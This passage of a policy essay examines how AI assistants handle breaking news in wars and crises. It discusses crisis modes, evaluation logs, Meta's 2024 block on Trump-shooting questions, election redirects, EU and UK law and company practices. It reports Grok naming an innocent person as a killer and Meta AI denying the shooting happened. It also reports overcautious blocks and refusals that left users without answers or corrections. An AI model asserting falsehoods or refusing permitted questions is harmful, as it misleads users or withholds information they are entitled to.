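The same rule should cover the names of suspects. Stockwell reports that Grok named an innocent person as Charlie Kirk's confirmed killer. He also describes amateur detectives using AI tools to sharpen blurry FBI pictures of the suspect, which changed the shape of his face. After the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, a false name for the attacker helped start riots across Britain. Users lose very little if an assistant waits until the police or a court has named someone, and naming the wrong person could get them attacked.

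The company could have people work on the hardest questions. Most users ask about the same few things, so one answer could serve many conversations. Grok replied 312 times under the fake airport video, and one reviewer could have supplied a sound answer for all of those replies in half an hour. Reviewing conversations individually would be impractical, since 20,000 of them at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours.

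Reviewers could write short, dated notes on the most common claims, which the assistant would retrieve first. The Community Note did something close to this by accident. Assistants may also be good at explaining existing corrections. Stockwell describes DebunkBot, a chatbot that researchers tested on 2,000 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Talking to it reduced their confidence in the theory by 20 percent, and some of the effect lasted two months. However, DebunkBot dealt with known theories, and in the first hours of a war someone has to establish the facts before a chatbot can argue for them.

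A mistake in a company's crisis note would reach every user. Without such a note, assistants' errors vary, so two users who compare answers may notice a conflict. Writing the notes also makes the company an editor of war news, which exposes it to pressure from governments. It should publish the notes with their times and corrections so that outsiders can see what it told people.

### Records that would show whether it worked

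A company that runs a crisis mode should be able to find out afterwards whether the mode helped. To do that, it needs to record the question, the time, the model version, which crisis rules were on, whether the assistant searched, and copies of any pages it retrieved. Without those copies, an auditor can't tell whether a wrong answer was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time.

The company could also generate two answers to a sample of questions, one with the mode on and one with it off, and show the user only one. Graders could compare the pairs a few weeks later. This would take some computing power, but because both answers would respond to the same question at the same moment, it would measure the effect directly and avoid most of the problems that make before-and-after comparisons unreliable.

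Such records are sensitive because a log of who asked about shelters, checkpoints or ways to avoid conscription would be useful to an army. Companies can reduce the risk by removing names and precise locations and deleting the rest after the review, but a small risk will remain because the question itself can identify a person.

### What earlier restrictions achieved

Meta tried something very like a crisis mode in July 2024. After a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, the company programmed Meta AI not to answer questions about the attack. Some users took the refusals as political censorship. Meta later said it had wanted to avoid giving out wrong information and should have updated the answers sooner. In a small number of cases, Meta AI had also answered that the shooting never happened.

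The episode shows three of the drawbacks: the block missed some wordings, it stayed in place after good reporting had appeared, and users guessed at the reason for it. A short statement that the assistant was temporarily declining questions about the attack, with a link to live coverage, would have addressed the guessing and perhaps made the block's overlong duration less of a problem.

Assistants have also had special rules for elections. In 2024 Google stopped Gemini from answering many election questions and suggested that users try Google Search. ChatGPT referred people who asked about American election results to the Associated Press and Reuters, and OpenAI later reported about 2 million such answers on election day and the day after. An assistant can therefore redirect people on a very large scale, but the count doesn't show how many of them followed the advice or whether they ended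 up better informed.

Elections are an easier case because everyone knows the date in advance and an official body announces the result. A company can spend months choosing which sources to send users to. In a coup, it would have to choose within the hour, and the two sides may be fighting over the official body itself.

In ISD's study, when analysts asked biased or malicious questions about the war in Ukraine, Gemini sometimes replied that it couldn't help with topics that "may be inappropriate or unsafe". It was the only one of the four chatbots to do so, and it also cited the fewest state-attributed sources. Maristany de las Casas counts the refusals in its favour. They may well have kept some propaganda out, but a refusal doesn't correct the false premise in a question, as a debunk would.

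Twitter, now X, set an older precedent in May 2022, when it introduced a crisis misinformation policy, starting with the war in Ukraine. Once several credible public sources had shown that a claim was misleading, Twitter would stop recommending posts that made it and put warnings over the most visible ones, prioritizing accounts such as state media and governments. Requiring evidence first protected true reports from hasty removal, but also meant the policy could do little in the hours before evidence existed. Elon Musk bought the company that October and dismissed many of its moderators, so there was little time to see how well the policy worked.

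### What European and British law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, contains a crisis mechanism that could now affect ChatGPT. The law defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health across the EU or in a large part of it (*Art. 36 DSA*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The European Commission can then require the largest services to assess whether they contribute to the threat, take measures of their own choosing against it and report on the results. The requirements last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more.

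This mechanism is too slow for the first night of a war. The Commission needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, and then has to give companies a reasonable time to act. Its definition of a crisis may also exclude many of those in which assistants have failed. The capture of Venezuela's president, for example, would be hard to describe as a serious threat to public security in Europe.

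The mechanism could, however, make companies prepare. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including harm to public security, whether or not there is a crisis.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never use search. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but this is not settled.

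The distinction matters because ChatGPT very probably made its worst known error about a new event without searching. If the law covered only answers that use search, a company could have the fewest duties when its assistant failed to look anything up.

The designation may help researchers sooner than it helps users. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its measures against them are adequate. If researchers obtained anonymised questions and answers from before and during a crisis, they could compare the two periods, which outside audits have been unable to do.

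In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations opposed a draft of the crisis mechanism that would have let the Commission declare a crisis alone and without a time limit. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that it would enable "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression". The final law added the Board's recommendation and the three-month limit. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* (2023) considers this an improvement but says the definition of a crisis is still vague and includes threats that have not yet caused harm.

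A separate article provides for voluntary crisis protocols, under which platforms might give prominence to information from governments or other "reliable" bodies. The DSA Observatory asks who decides which bodies are reliable, which the law leaves open. It is usually sensible to put the authorities' advice first during a flood, but in a war that involves an EU member state, the same measure could put one belligerent's account of the fighting at the top of every answer.

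EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reported in January that the Commission and the Board would prepare such a protocol for large-scale, cross-border information operations. The Board was still discussing its development on 19 November, according to the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026). The Commission is also revising its election guidelines, partly to take account of generative AI, and the Board expects it to adopt them before the end of the year.

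Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, moved faster. Its *Crisis response protocol*, published in June 2026, recommends that online services prepare a plan for surges of illegal content or content harmful to children, and that some of them open a dedicated channel for the police. Digital Watch's *Ofcom confirms platform crisis protocols under UK Online Safety Act* adds that services should record key decisions and review their response afterwards. Parliament still had to consider the measures at that point.

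Ofcom's plan would do little about wrong answers from assistants. The new measure on illegal content belongs to the code for user-to-user services, where people see what others post. Grok's public replies appear on such a service, but a private conversation with Claude or ChatGPT fits that description much less clearly. More importantly, a wrong answer about whether a missile hit a port is usually legal. Ofcom's requirement to keep records and review them is still a good model for AI companies, because it doesn't require a regulator to decide what is true.

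### What the companies do now

Most of the companies' known measures for breaking news are permanent rules that apply to a war as they do to any other recent event.

| Company | Known practice | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT decides whether to search, and users can make it search | Whether that decision changes when a war begins |
| Google | Hides AI Overviews for some breaking news and shows articles | Which searches this covers, and whether Gemini has a similar rule |
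| Anthropic | Instructs Claude not to confirm or deny later events without a search | Whether Claude gets extra instructions for particular events |
| Meta | Blocked answers about the 2024 attempt on Trump's life | Whether it would do the same in a war |
| xAI | Grok answers in public on X and draws on Community Notes | What rules it follows for unverified footage |

Anthropic's instruction is the closest to what a crisis mode would need, because it covers cases where the model has no evidence and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the event. Google's practice is the most cautious, but it applies to the summaries above search results, and people who open Gemini may still get an answer. xAI faces the hardest problem of the five, because everyone who reads the thread can see a mistaken reply from Grok.

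Companies may well have internal plans that they don't publish, and there are reasons to keep some details private. A propagandist who knew exactly how many outlets an assistant requires could create that many. But companies could publish the general rules without much risk. Users would then know why an assistant declined a question, and auditors could check whether it followed its policy.

An organisation that relies on an assistant can set up much of this itself. OpenAI's developer tools already let developers force a search on every question and restrict it to chosen sites. A newsroom or an aid agency could prepare a list of sites for each region where it works, including local outlets and both sides' official channels, and name the person who may switch the restriction on. It could also decide in advance which questions staff must never answer using an assistant alone, such as whether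 a road is safe to use.
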